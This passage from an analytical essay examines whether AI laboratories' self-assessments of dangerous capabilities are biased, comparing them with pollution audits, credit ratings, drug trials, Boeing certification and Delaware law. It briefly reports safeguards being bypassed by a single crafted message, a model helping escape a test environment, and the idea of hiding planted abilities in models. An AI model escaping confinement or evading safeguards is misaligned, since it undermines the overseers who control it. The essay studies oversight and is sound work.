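In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to hardened systems. Someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

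In both cyber cases, the outside evaluator found less than the laboratory did. That fits the laboratories' argument that their own staff are better at elicitation, but Irregular attacked different targets and worked without public internet access, so the results can't show which team was better. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, and a company has little reason to hide an outside result that makes its model look safer.

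SecureBio's results were less reassuring. On a test of evading biosecurity screening, a version of Astra trained not to refuse gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks, although the group's experts doubted that the plan would be practical. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra was below Critical in biology, but a panel deciding that question would want to discuss it.

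Outsiders have also been more worried than the laboratory, as METR was about Anthropic's mid-July models. OpenAI judged its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex sufficient even though Britain's AI Security Institute had needed only about 10 hours to write a single message that got past them. With up to 200 tries, that message worked on 78% of the forbidden requests in OpenAI's test set.

### A "no" that Anthropic called subjective

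Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's policy then had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's automated tests had largely stopped being useful because Opus 4.6 did so well on them, so the company surveyed its staff. According to the model's system card, none of the 16 surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. They use the model every day and know what the job involves, so their opinion has some value. But 16 colleagues are a small sample, they may own shares in the company, and they were in effect being asked whether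 a machine could do a junior version of their own job.

Anthropic's finding was negative, but the company still did much of the work that a positive one would have required. A positive finding would have called for a written case explaining how the model might pursue harmful goals of its own and what the company had done about it. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. Writing the report regardless of the finding is a sensible way to handle a threshold nobody can measure well, and it makes the negative finding rather weak evidence of bias.

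### Thresholds that moved

Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold. Its wording on AI research has changed several times:

| Date | What would count as crossing |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Automating entry-level research; at a higher level, dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one |
| April 2026 | The same, measured by AI's overall capabilities and not by researchers' productivity |
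| July 2026 | Faster tools do not count if the overall pace stays flat |

The February change mattered most because Anthropic had just said that it could barely rule out the lower level, which the new policy no longer covered. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, called for another threshold somewhere between what Opus 4.6 could do and runaway progress. It also objected that nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks were no longer on the list of things Anthropic checks. However, Anthropic kept ASL-3 protection against ordinary chemical and biological weapons for essentially all its models, and did not redefine that threshold to escape its 2025 finding.

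Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, and the change probably did reflect what the company had meant. But the median respondent in the Opus 4.6 survey estimated that the model had doubled their own productivity, so Anthropic ruled out the reading of the policy that its models were closest to meeting.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a frank reason for its February rewrite. He wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since crossing a threshold could force the company to slow down while its rivals kept going. Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Karnofsky's account is the best direct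 evidence that the pressure exists, because an insider who defends the company's decisions has no obvious reason to invent it.

Anthropic's remedy was to drop its commitment to pause when it couldn't meet the required safeguards. Staff can now report a dangerous ability without stopping the company's work, which should make them more candid. In the earlier example, this lowers C, what the company loses by declaring a danger. But the commitment to pause also protected the public, and a candid report that a model is dangerous is worth less to them if the company doesn't have to act on it.

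On 14 May 2025, eight days before it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, Anthropic also amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. Any company would struggle to stop employees who steal, but changing the rule just before it first applied looks bad.

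OpenAI made the main changes to its framework in April 2025, when it reduced four risk levels to two and moved persuasion out. OpenAI said that each remaining level now mapped to specific commitments. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but it would now consider releasing High models with safeguards. The old rule applied to a model's risk after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough protections could already have passed, which makes the change smaller than it sounds. The first High finding in biology came three months after these changes.

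OpenAI has not changed its Critical threshold for cyberattacks since April 2025. It applied that wording to Astra, although a small edit to "many" or "hardened" could have let it avoid finding that Astra met the threshold. The change to the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex reflects less well on OpenAI, because it announced what it had meant in the same document that relied on that meaning.

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, also describes two looser cases at other companies. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the rule didn't apply to a model built for coding. In February 2026 Google released an upgrade to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first relied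 on the older model's risk evaluations, and later said it had run additional ones. The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its cases aren't a representative sample. But in these two, xAI decided that its test didn't apply and Google at first decided that it didn't need a new one, so neither company needed to hide a dangerous result.

### How much the record can settle

The record rules out the claim that a laboratory will never declare its own model dangerous, but it provides much less evidence about whether laboratories have a moderate bias against doing so. A laboratory that declares a model Critical at a 20% probability and one that does so at 2% would both have declared Astra Critical once it had broken into a hardened browser. They would differ only on models with a probability between 2% and 20%, and laboratories don't publish the probabilities behind their findings.

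Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many negative findings were wrong. A rise in positive findings could mean that companies have become more honest or that models have become more capable. Attacks by criminals may expose a missed ability years later or not at all. The break-in at Hugging Face came closest to an independent check, and it happened by accident. OpenAI later built a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that confine its models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only one of them, even though it had recently helped break out of a real test environment.

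Even if we knew which models had really crossed a threshold, there would be too few cases to judge how reliable a laboratory's findings are. A laboratory that wrongly clears one in five such models would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting its first five right.

The companies also reported nearly all of this evidence themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Both omissions could only have made its models look weaker than they were, though Anthropic thought the risk of having badly underestimated them was low. Outsiders learned of the omissions because Anthropic chose to make them public, for which it deserves credit.

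If the laboratories gave an outside team access to older models they had cleared by a narrow margin, such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Opus 4.6, the team could retest them with current methods and count how many of the negative findings still held.

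## What happens in other industries when the assessed party chooses or pays the assessor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest causal evidence on this question from any industry. The economists ran a retest of this kind on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and at about half of the factories they also changed who chose and paid the auditor.

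### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat's dirtier factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to sample its air and water emissions. To prevent cheating, auditors had to be recertified every two years, the regulator could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical factory cost about 40,000 rupees, and factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

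In 2009 the researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the readings | One unannounced round near the end, for research only | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% |
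| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ran from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days after the auditor. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with what the factory was emitting.

The ordinary audits often understated pollution. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

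Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and each reported more pollution at the factories with reformed audits, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured the factories' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary). A few very dirty factories in the other group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This is probably because factories cleaned up where an honest reading would have brought a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions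 against factories at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against factories just above the limit.

The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the remeasurement. The bonus started a year later, and reported pollution in the reformed group then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. A factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a fund pays the bill, and an auditor nobody checks can take a higher fee without doing more work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the common fund Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI assessors would be enough unless someone also repeated a sample of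 the tests.

Many of Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do that, so we should not expect the same reform to bring an 80% improvement in AI. The result that applies best to AI is that the same firm behaved differently under different terms, which is a good reason to look at an evaluator's contract as well as its reputation.

### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

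A credit rating is more like a capability finding than a pollution reading is, because honest analysts can disagree about it. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy can't easily explain why the gap closed, because it should have affected both agencies' ratings.

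The rise in S&P's ratings was small, averaging about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category (Jiang and colleagues, 2011). It saved the average issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only where it could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker and a better rating was worth more. This pattern makes an innocent explanation, such as a general change in S&P's methods, less likely.

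The study doesn't show which set of ratings was more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. Investors also have interests of their own. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulated investors must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research suggesting that clients' existing investments also bias such ratings, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise it. Similarly, if the businesses that use an AI model paid for its evaluation, they would often want it released as much as the laboratory did.

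Separating the people who judge from the people who sell may help even inside one company. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied one agency's ratings of complex mortgage-related securities and found that its internal surveillance team judged more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This gives some support to the AI industry's own advice to keep a laboratory's testers apart from its developers.

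The S&P study is the best guide to moderate bias, which the laboratories' record can't confirm or rule out. A shift of a fifth of a rating category makes no difference to most bonds, but it matters a great deal for a bond close to the lowest rating a pension fund may buy. A similar bias would matter in the same way for an AI model near a capability threshold.

### Who sponsors the drug trial

In medicine, a company with a stake in a study's result often pays for the study and designs it. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, pooled research on whether this affects the results. Its 2017 review covered 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

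Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* gives the effects as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
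| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Found favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

These are correlations, and some of the difference could reflect good judgment, because a company may pay mainly for trials of products that looked promising in early results. But conclusions also matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83, and a company's skill at choosing promising products wouldn't explain that.

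The reviewers found that sponsored studies did no worse on the standard measures of bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly, and did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. They concluded that the standard checklists miss whatever causes the difference in results. They told Medical Xpress (2017) that a sponsor can influence how researchers frame the question, design the study, analyse the data and choose which results to report. An AI evaluator could likewise pass every item on an independence checklist while answering a question that the laboratory had picked because it was unlikely to reveal a dangerous capability.

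*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* has figures on two possible remedies, mixed funding and published protocols. Among trials with at least some industry funding, results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference, with favourable results in 90% of trials that published it and 84% of those that didn't. These rates are higher than for trials in general, because successful trials attract more citations. The protocol figures are still mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes that publishing a test plan will be enough.

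The conflict of interest looks worse for AI laboratories than for drug companies, because sloppy work helps a laboratory when it tests for dangerous capabilities. A drug company usually wants its trial to find an effect, so sloppy work may hurt the company by hiding a real benefit. The closest medical equivalent to a dangerous-capability test is a company looking for harm from its own product. The Cochrane evidence is thinnest on such studies, with only four papers and a confidence interval too wide to show even the direction of any effect.

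### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate the work of certifying aircraft to manufacturers' employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays and supervises them. The FAA has relied on this arrangement for more than 50 years because the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best, which is also AI laboratories' main argument for testing their own models.

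*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA.

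The FAA at first kept the job of approving the safety documents for MCAS, new software on the 737 MAX, then delegated that to Boeing as well. MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on one sensor even though the plane had two. Bad sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA (Business Jet Traveler). The committee found several such cases and noted that no rule had required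 the employees to tell the FAA.

The way Boeing managed these employees discouraged them from speaking up. Before 2005, engineers in this role dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the later system, Boeing appointed them and routed their communication through its own managers. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure".

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but its main criticisms don't depend on their politics. An FAA-commissioned review team of aviation authorities also found that Boeing's procedures kept its employees from raising concerns freely. In February 2017, a month before certification, unions representing FAA staff warned the agency that expecting a company under financial pressure to always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature".

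Delegation doesn't usually end in disaster. American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while manufacturers did much of the certification work. Keeping the work inside the FAA might not have been enough either, because its senior managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on at least two other safety questions. The case is good evidence of how information gets lost when a manufacturer's employees also act for its regulator, but it can't show how often delegation causes a wrong decision.

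Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and a company that interferes with their work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA can't delegate work on new critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing still pays these employees, and an expert panel that the act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation but still left some, particularly over salaries and furloughs.

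The duty to disclose would transfer easily to AI. California's SB 53 protects some employees who choose to report a danger, but it doesn't require a laboratory's testers to tell an outside body about a worrying result. Such a duty would reveal dangers that staff know about but the company hasn't reported, though not capabilities that nobody at the laboratory has found.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley did for auditors

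After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the auditors' oversight board that some people want to copy for AI. EY (2017), one of the big audit firms, says this ended more than 100 years of self-regulation. The act also moved the power to hire and pay a listed company's auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the money still comes from the company. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, and required the partner leading each audit to step aside after five years instead of seven. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

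*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Consulting and other non-audit services fell from almost 51% of what auditors earned from their audit clients in 2002 to about 21% in 2005. The quality of financial reporting seems to have risen, but the evidence that the act caused this is weak. Stock exchanges changed their own rules at about the same time, and four of the five largest audit firms had spun off their consulting arms before the act passed. Unlike the Gujarat study, these studies had no comparison group of similar companies that the act didn't affect.

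Some research suggests that the independence rules made little difference. Economists Incorporated's *Auditor Independence* concludes that independence improves the quality of reported earnings but that the economic effect may be small. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied financially distressed companies, whose auditors must decide whether to warn that the client may not survive. Auditors who earned more from consulting for a client were no less likely to issue the warning.

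The evidence from auditing is a real challenge to the case for banning AI evaluators from consulting for the laboratories they test. But a large audit firm has thousands of clients, and it risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it stays quiet about one that then fails. An AI evaluator may have three clients, and if it misses a dangerous ability, people may never find out. The auditing evidence is also of little use in judging a more drastic change, taking the choice of assessor away from the company, because Sarbanes-Oxley left that choice with the company.

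The act's political history may be more relevant to AI than its measured effects. Its most expensive requirement was that auditors vouch for a company's internal controls against fraud and error. Companies complained, regulators relaxed the rules in 2007, and Congress permanently exempted smaller companies in 2010. Coates and Srinivasan point out that such a law's costs are much easier to measure than its benefits, which makes it easy to criticize. A law governing AI evaluators would have the same weakness, because laboratories could measure the delays it caused but nobody could count the attacks it prevented.

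### Why a negative finding is harder to check

Gujarat's reformers could check whether an auditor was right by measuring again. Other industries have slower or cruder ways of finding out, but there may never be a decisive test of a finding that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability.

| Field | How to check a clean result | What exposes an error if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | Measure the same pollutant again | Visible damage, sometimes |
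| Bonds | Count defaults among similar ratings | Defaults, over years |
| Drugs | Repeat the trial | Harm to patients, if doctors connect it to the drug |
| Aircraft | Inspect the design and test it | Accidents |
| Company accounts | Compare them with bank and sales records | Bankruptcy or a whistleblower |
| AI capabilities | Test the model again, with more effort | Misuse, or a later demonstration of the ability |

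If a second team also fails to get the model to perform the dangerous task, both teams may have missed the ability.

This makes spot checks a weaker deterrent. Suppose an evaluator would gain $1 million in future business from being lenient, and an overseer repeats 20% of its tests, the same rate as in Gujarat. If the second test always caught a wrong negative finding, a penalty of more than $5 million would make leniency unprofitable. But if the second test caught only 40% of them, like the less well-equipped outside team in the earlier example, a wrong finding would have an 8% chance of exposure and the penalty would have to exceed $12.5 million. Few tests involve a model near a threshold, so an overseer could repeat all of those. That would raise the chance of exposure to 40% and lower the necessary penalty to $2.5 million.

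Large penalties would also punish honest evaluators, because a team can miss an ability without having been lenient. To avoid the penalties, a small nonprofit might refuse the work or call every model dangerous.

In a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues mention, Rahman suggests that an overseer can check an assessor without waiting to learn whether its reports were right, by secretly changing something and seeing whether the assessor reports it. For AI, the overseer could train a known, harmless ability into a copy of a model, hide it from ordinary questioning, and include that copy among the models an evaluator has to test. The overseer would know the right answer, so it could publish how often each evaluator missed the ability and pay a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one a model picked up in ordinary training, so the results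 would be only a rough guide to how many real dangers the evaluator misses.

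## Where the comparison with corporate law holds and where it fails

Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules protect a company and its shareholders from insiders who profit at their expense. When a laboratory wrongly clears a dangerous model, the insiders and shareholders may both profit while outsiders lose. A court would therefore usually not overturn the finding.

In the invented wind farm deal, the parent gained $8 million and the minority shareholders lost $8 million. In the laboratory example, with a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, a negative finding left the laboratory $100 million better off and everyone else $900 million worse off. Anyone with 1% of the laboratory's shares, whether a director or an outside investor, would gain about $1 million.

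Corporate law doesn't treat a benefit that goes to all shareholders alike as a conflict of interest, so the laboratory's director keeps the protection of the business judgment rule. Delaware judges even count his shares in his favour because, as Vice Chancellor Travis Laster explained in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a director who owns shares wants the company to do well.

Some insiders could still be "interested" in the legal sense. A chief executive who gets a large cash bonus for launching by December gains something that other shareholders don't. But if most directors had no such bonus and knew about his, the board's approval would normally restore the presumption.

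A wrong finding can also hurt shareholders, as it did in the example when the chance of a crossing was above 20%. Directors who owned shares would lose money too, so a lawsuit would have to accuse them of carelessness, and Delaware courts excuse carelessness short of gross negligence.

### An attempt to count harm to outsiders

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, asked the Court of Chancery to close this gap. Most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that own shares across the whole market, so if Meta raises its profits by damaging the wider economy, their other holdings lose value. McRitchie argued that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of diversified portfolios. Under that theory, Mark Zuckerberg, whose Meta shares were worth about $67.6 billion, would have a conflict of interest, and the defendants would have to prove that Meta's business model was fair.

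That theory would fit an AI laboratory well. An executive with most of his wealth in the company gains when the certifier finds no dangerous capabilities, while a pension fund with shares in many companies bears part of any resulting harm.

Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and he called state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities" (the costs a business imposes on others). Companies that disliked a stricter rule could incorporate in another state. He also cited a drawback of McRitchie's theory. Someone who owns shares in every competitor may want them all to produce less and charge more. An investor in every AI laboratory might likewise welcome a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety.

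*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) interprets the ruling as leaving boards free, but not obliged, to reduce harm to outsiders. The same deference that protects a board when it finds no dangerous capability would protect it when it errs on the side of caution and finds one, so directors can't claim that the law forces them to clear a model.

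Delaware's conflict rules are therefore useful as a model for a legislature or a laboratory. A few other parts of existing law might apply directly to a finding, but all are limited in scope.

### Breaking the law on purpose

Directors act disloyally if they knowingly have their company break the law, even when the company profits. Some scholars of law and economics have treated a fine as a price that a company may choose to pay, but Laster wrote that this argument is wrong under Delaware corporate law.

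The rule gives California's SB 53 somewhat more force than its small penalties alone would. A board that knowingly published a false risk report because the fine was small would breach its duty of loyalty, and a shareholder could sue over any loss to the company.

But the shareholder would have to show that the directors knew. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a weak test the directors believed in would not count. The rule would matter more under a law that barred a release until an outside evaluator agreed with the finding, because directors could hardly skip that step by accident.

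### The duty to monitor

The duty to monitor comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore that system once it exists. The court described a claim for breach of this duty as possibly the hardest in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

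Blue Bell, a Texas company, made little except ice cream. In 2015 three people died after the bacterium listeria got into its products. According to the shareholder who sued, the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board's minutes for those years don't mention them. The directors did hear in September 2014 that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's chief justice, Leo Strine, let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for the company and the board appeared to have made no effort to monitor it. The directors pointed to government inspections and staff safety manuals, but Strine held that these did not amount to a system for informing the board. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's directors couldn't rely on tests by METR or a government institute if nobody reported the results to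 them.

Boeing's shareholders relied on the same duty when they sued after the two 737 MAX crashes. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the case against the directors continue. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* explains that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no reporting system for airplane safety. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

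The shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf over its losses, so the money belonged to the company and not to the families of the 346 people who died in the crashes, who had to rely on other law. If the crashes had cost Boeing nothing, the shareholders would have had no loss to recover.

Whether the duty covers dangerous capabilities is untested. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had decided a claim about failure to oversee AI risk. Some of the new scholarship is about a different problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, is about companies that use AI to watch for fraud or security breaches.

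The duty probably applies to the specialist laboratories. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* finds no clear judicial definition of "mission critical", but suggests that the term may cover legal compliance in the core business of a single-business company, where a failure could stop it from operating. OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, and California and the EU now regulate how they assess its risks. The duty is less certain to apply to Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising.

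Even so, a court would ask only whether the directors tried to stay informed. Strine observed that shareholders usually lose if the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. A court dismissed one such claim against General Motors even though customers had died, because the company had a reporting system and the shareholders argued that it should have had a better one.

OpenAI has a safety committee and Anthropic's board receives risk reports, so a suit against either company's directors over a mistaken finding would probably fail. The duty of oversight gives directors a good reason to set up a committee and read its reports, but much less reason to ask whether the testers tried hard enough.

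Monitoring suits also take a long time to reach a verdict, if they ever do. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yehonatan Shiman describes an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers that went to trial on 16 July 2025. The trial was perhaps the first of its kind in Delaware involving a public company's director, and it came nearly 29 years after *Caremark*.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated purpose, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors' duty to balance these interests would seem to protect a victim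 of an attack that a model made possible.

Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to people just because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by that conduct can't sue under this section, though they might be able to sue under other laws.

Under Section 367, only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A foundation worried about AI safety could probably afford $2 million of shares in a listed company, but 2% of an unlisted company worth $500 billion is $10 billion.

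The foundation would probably still lose. The directors satisfy their duty if they were informed and disinterested and at least one person of "ordinary, sound judgment" would approve the decision. Almost any borderline finding would pass that test. For example, someone who had seen only Irregular's tests of Astra could sensibly have put the model below Critical.

Under section 365, owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict over balancing, though the foundation might argue that directors who own shares are not disinterested. If the charter has the usual clause protecting directors, those with no other conflict would normally not have to pay damages. The duty also falls on the board, while at Anthropic two officers ordinarily make the finding.

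Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that such a suit is unlikely to succeed. They point out that neither the statute nor any court has explained how to strike the balance, so directors could, for example, give profit a weight of a third or only a fifth. Fried and Reiter worry about this freedom on behalf of investors, but directors could also use it to favour profit.

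Andrew Muchin Goldblatt makes that argument in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026), whose abstract appears on LexBlog. The legislature designed the benefit corporation for ordinary companies that wanted to add a public purpose, and the form protects their directors when they give up some profit. Because OpenAI had its mission before it sought profit, the same protection now covers directors who give up some of that mission.

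OpenAI's charter partly corrects this by requiring directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, a rule the attorneys general insisted on. A director who cleared a model to protect revenue would breach that rule. The charter also shields directors from liability for following the rule, so they can report a dangerous capability, even when doing so loses the company money, without fearing a suit from investors.

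Enforcement is the weak point. Shareholders would have gained from the breach, so they have little reason to sue. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who would first have to find out about the breach.

### Prices, damages and lawyers

Even if the law did protect outsiders, a judge would find a capability harder to review than a price. An expert valuing a wind farm can look at what similar farms sold for, but there are no sales that reveal how large a dangerous capability is. Other laboratories' results on similar models give a rough comparison, but those laboratories may have missed the same capability.

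This makes the burden of proof more important than in corporate law. When a model is near a threshold, two honest experts may often be equally persuasive, and the side with the burden then loses.

Damages can also make up for a bad price, even years later. The Southern Peru judgment, roughly $2 billion with interest, came about seven years after Grupo México proposed its deal. No judgment can compensate people who have died in an attack, and the laboratory may not have the money to pay their families. Someone therefore has to review a finding before the release. Delaware's judges can already block a merger before it closes, but they would need technical evidence within weeks.

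Shareholders have good reasons to look for wrongdoing. Their lawyers often work for a share of what they recover, and in the Southern Peru case the court awarded the lawyers about $300 million. Shareholders can also demand some of a company's internal records, although Delaware narrowed that right in 2025. The Blue Bell shareholder built his case on board minutes. In the Boeing case, Weil (2021) reports, the court held that if favorable information was missing from the records the company produced, it could reasonably infer that the information did not exist. Companies therefore have a reason to write down what their boards did about safety.

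The public has nothing comparable. Most people at risk from a model don't know it, and each person's chance of harm is too small to justify paying a lawyer. They can read the risk report that SB 53 requires, but the laboratory writes it. An attorney general can demand more information, though usually only after learning that something may be wrong.

### What carries over

Delaware courts first ask who gains from a decision. That approach would work for AI laboratories if the definition of a gain were widened to include benefits that all shareholders enjoy while outsiders bear the risk. Anyone with a significant holding in the laboratory would then count as interested.

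Employees and business partners with large claims on a laboratory's future profits can push it towards profit even if ordinary investors have little power. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) calls them "superstakeholders". OpenAI's staff showed their power in 2023, when their threat to leave helped bring Sam Altman back.

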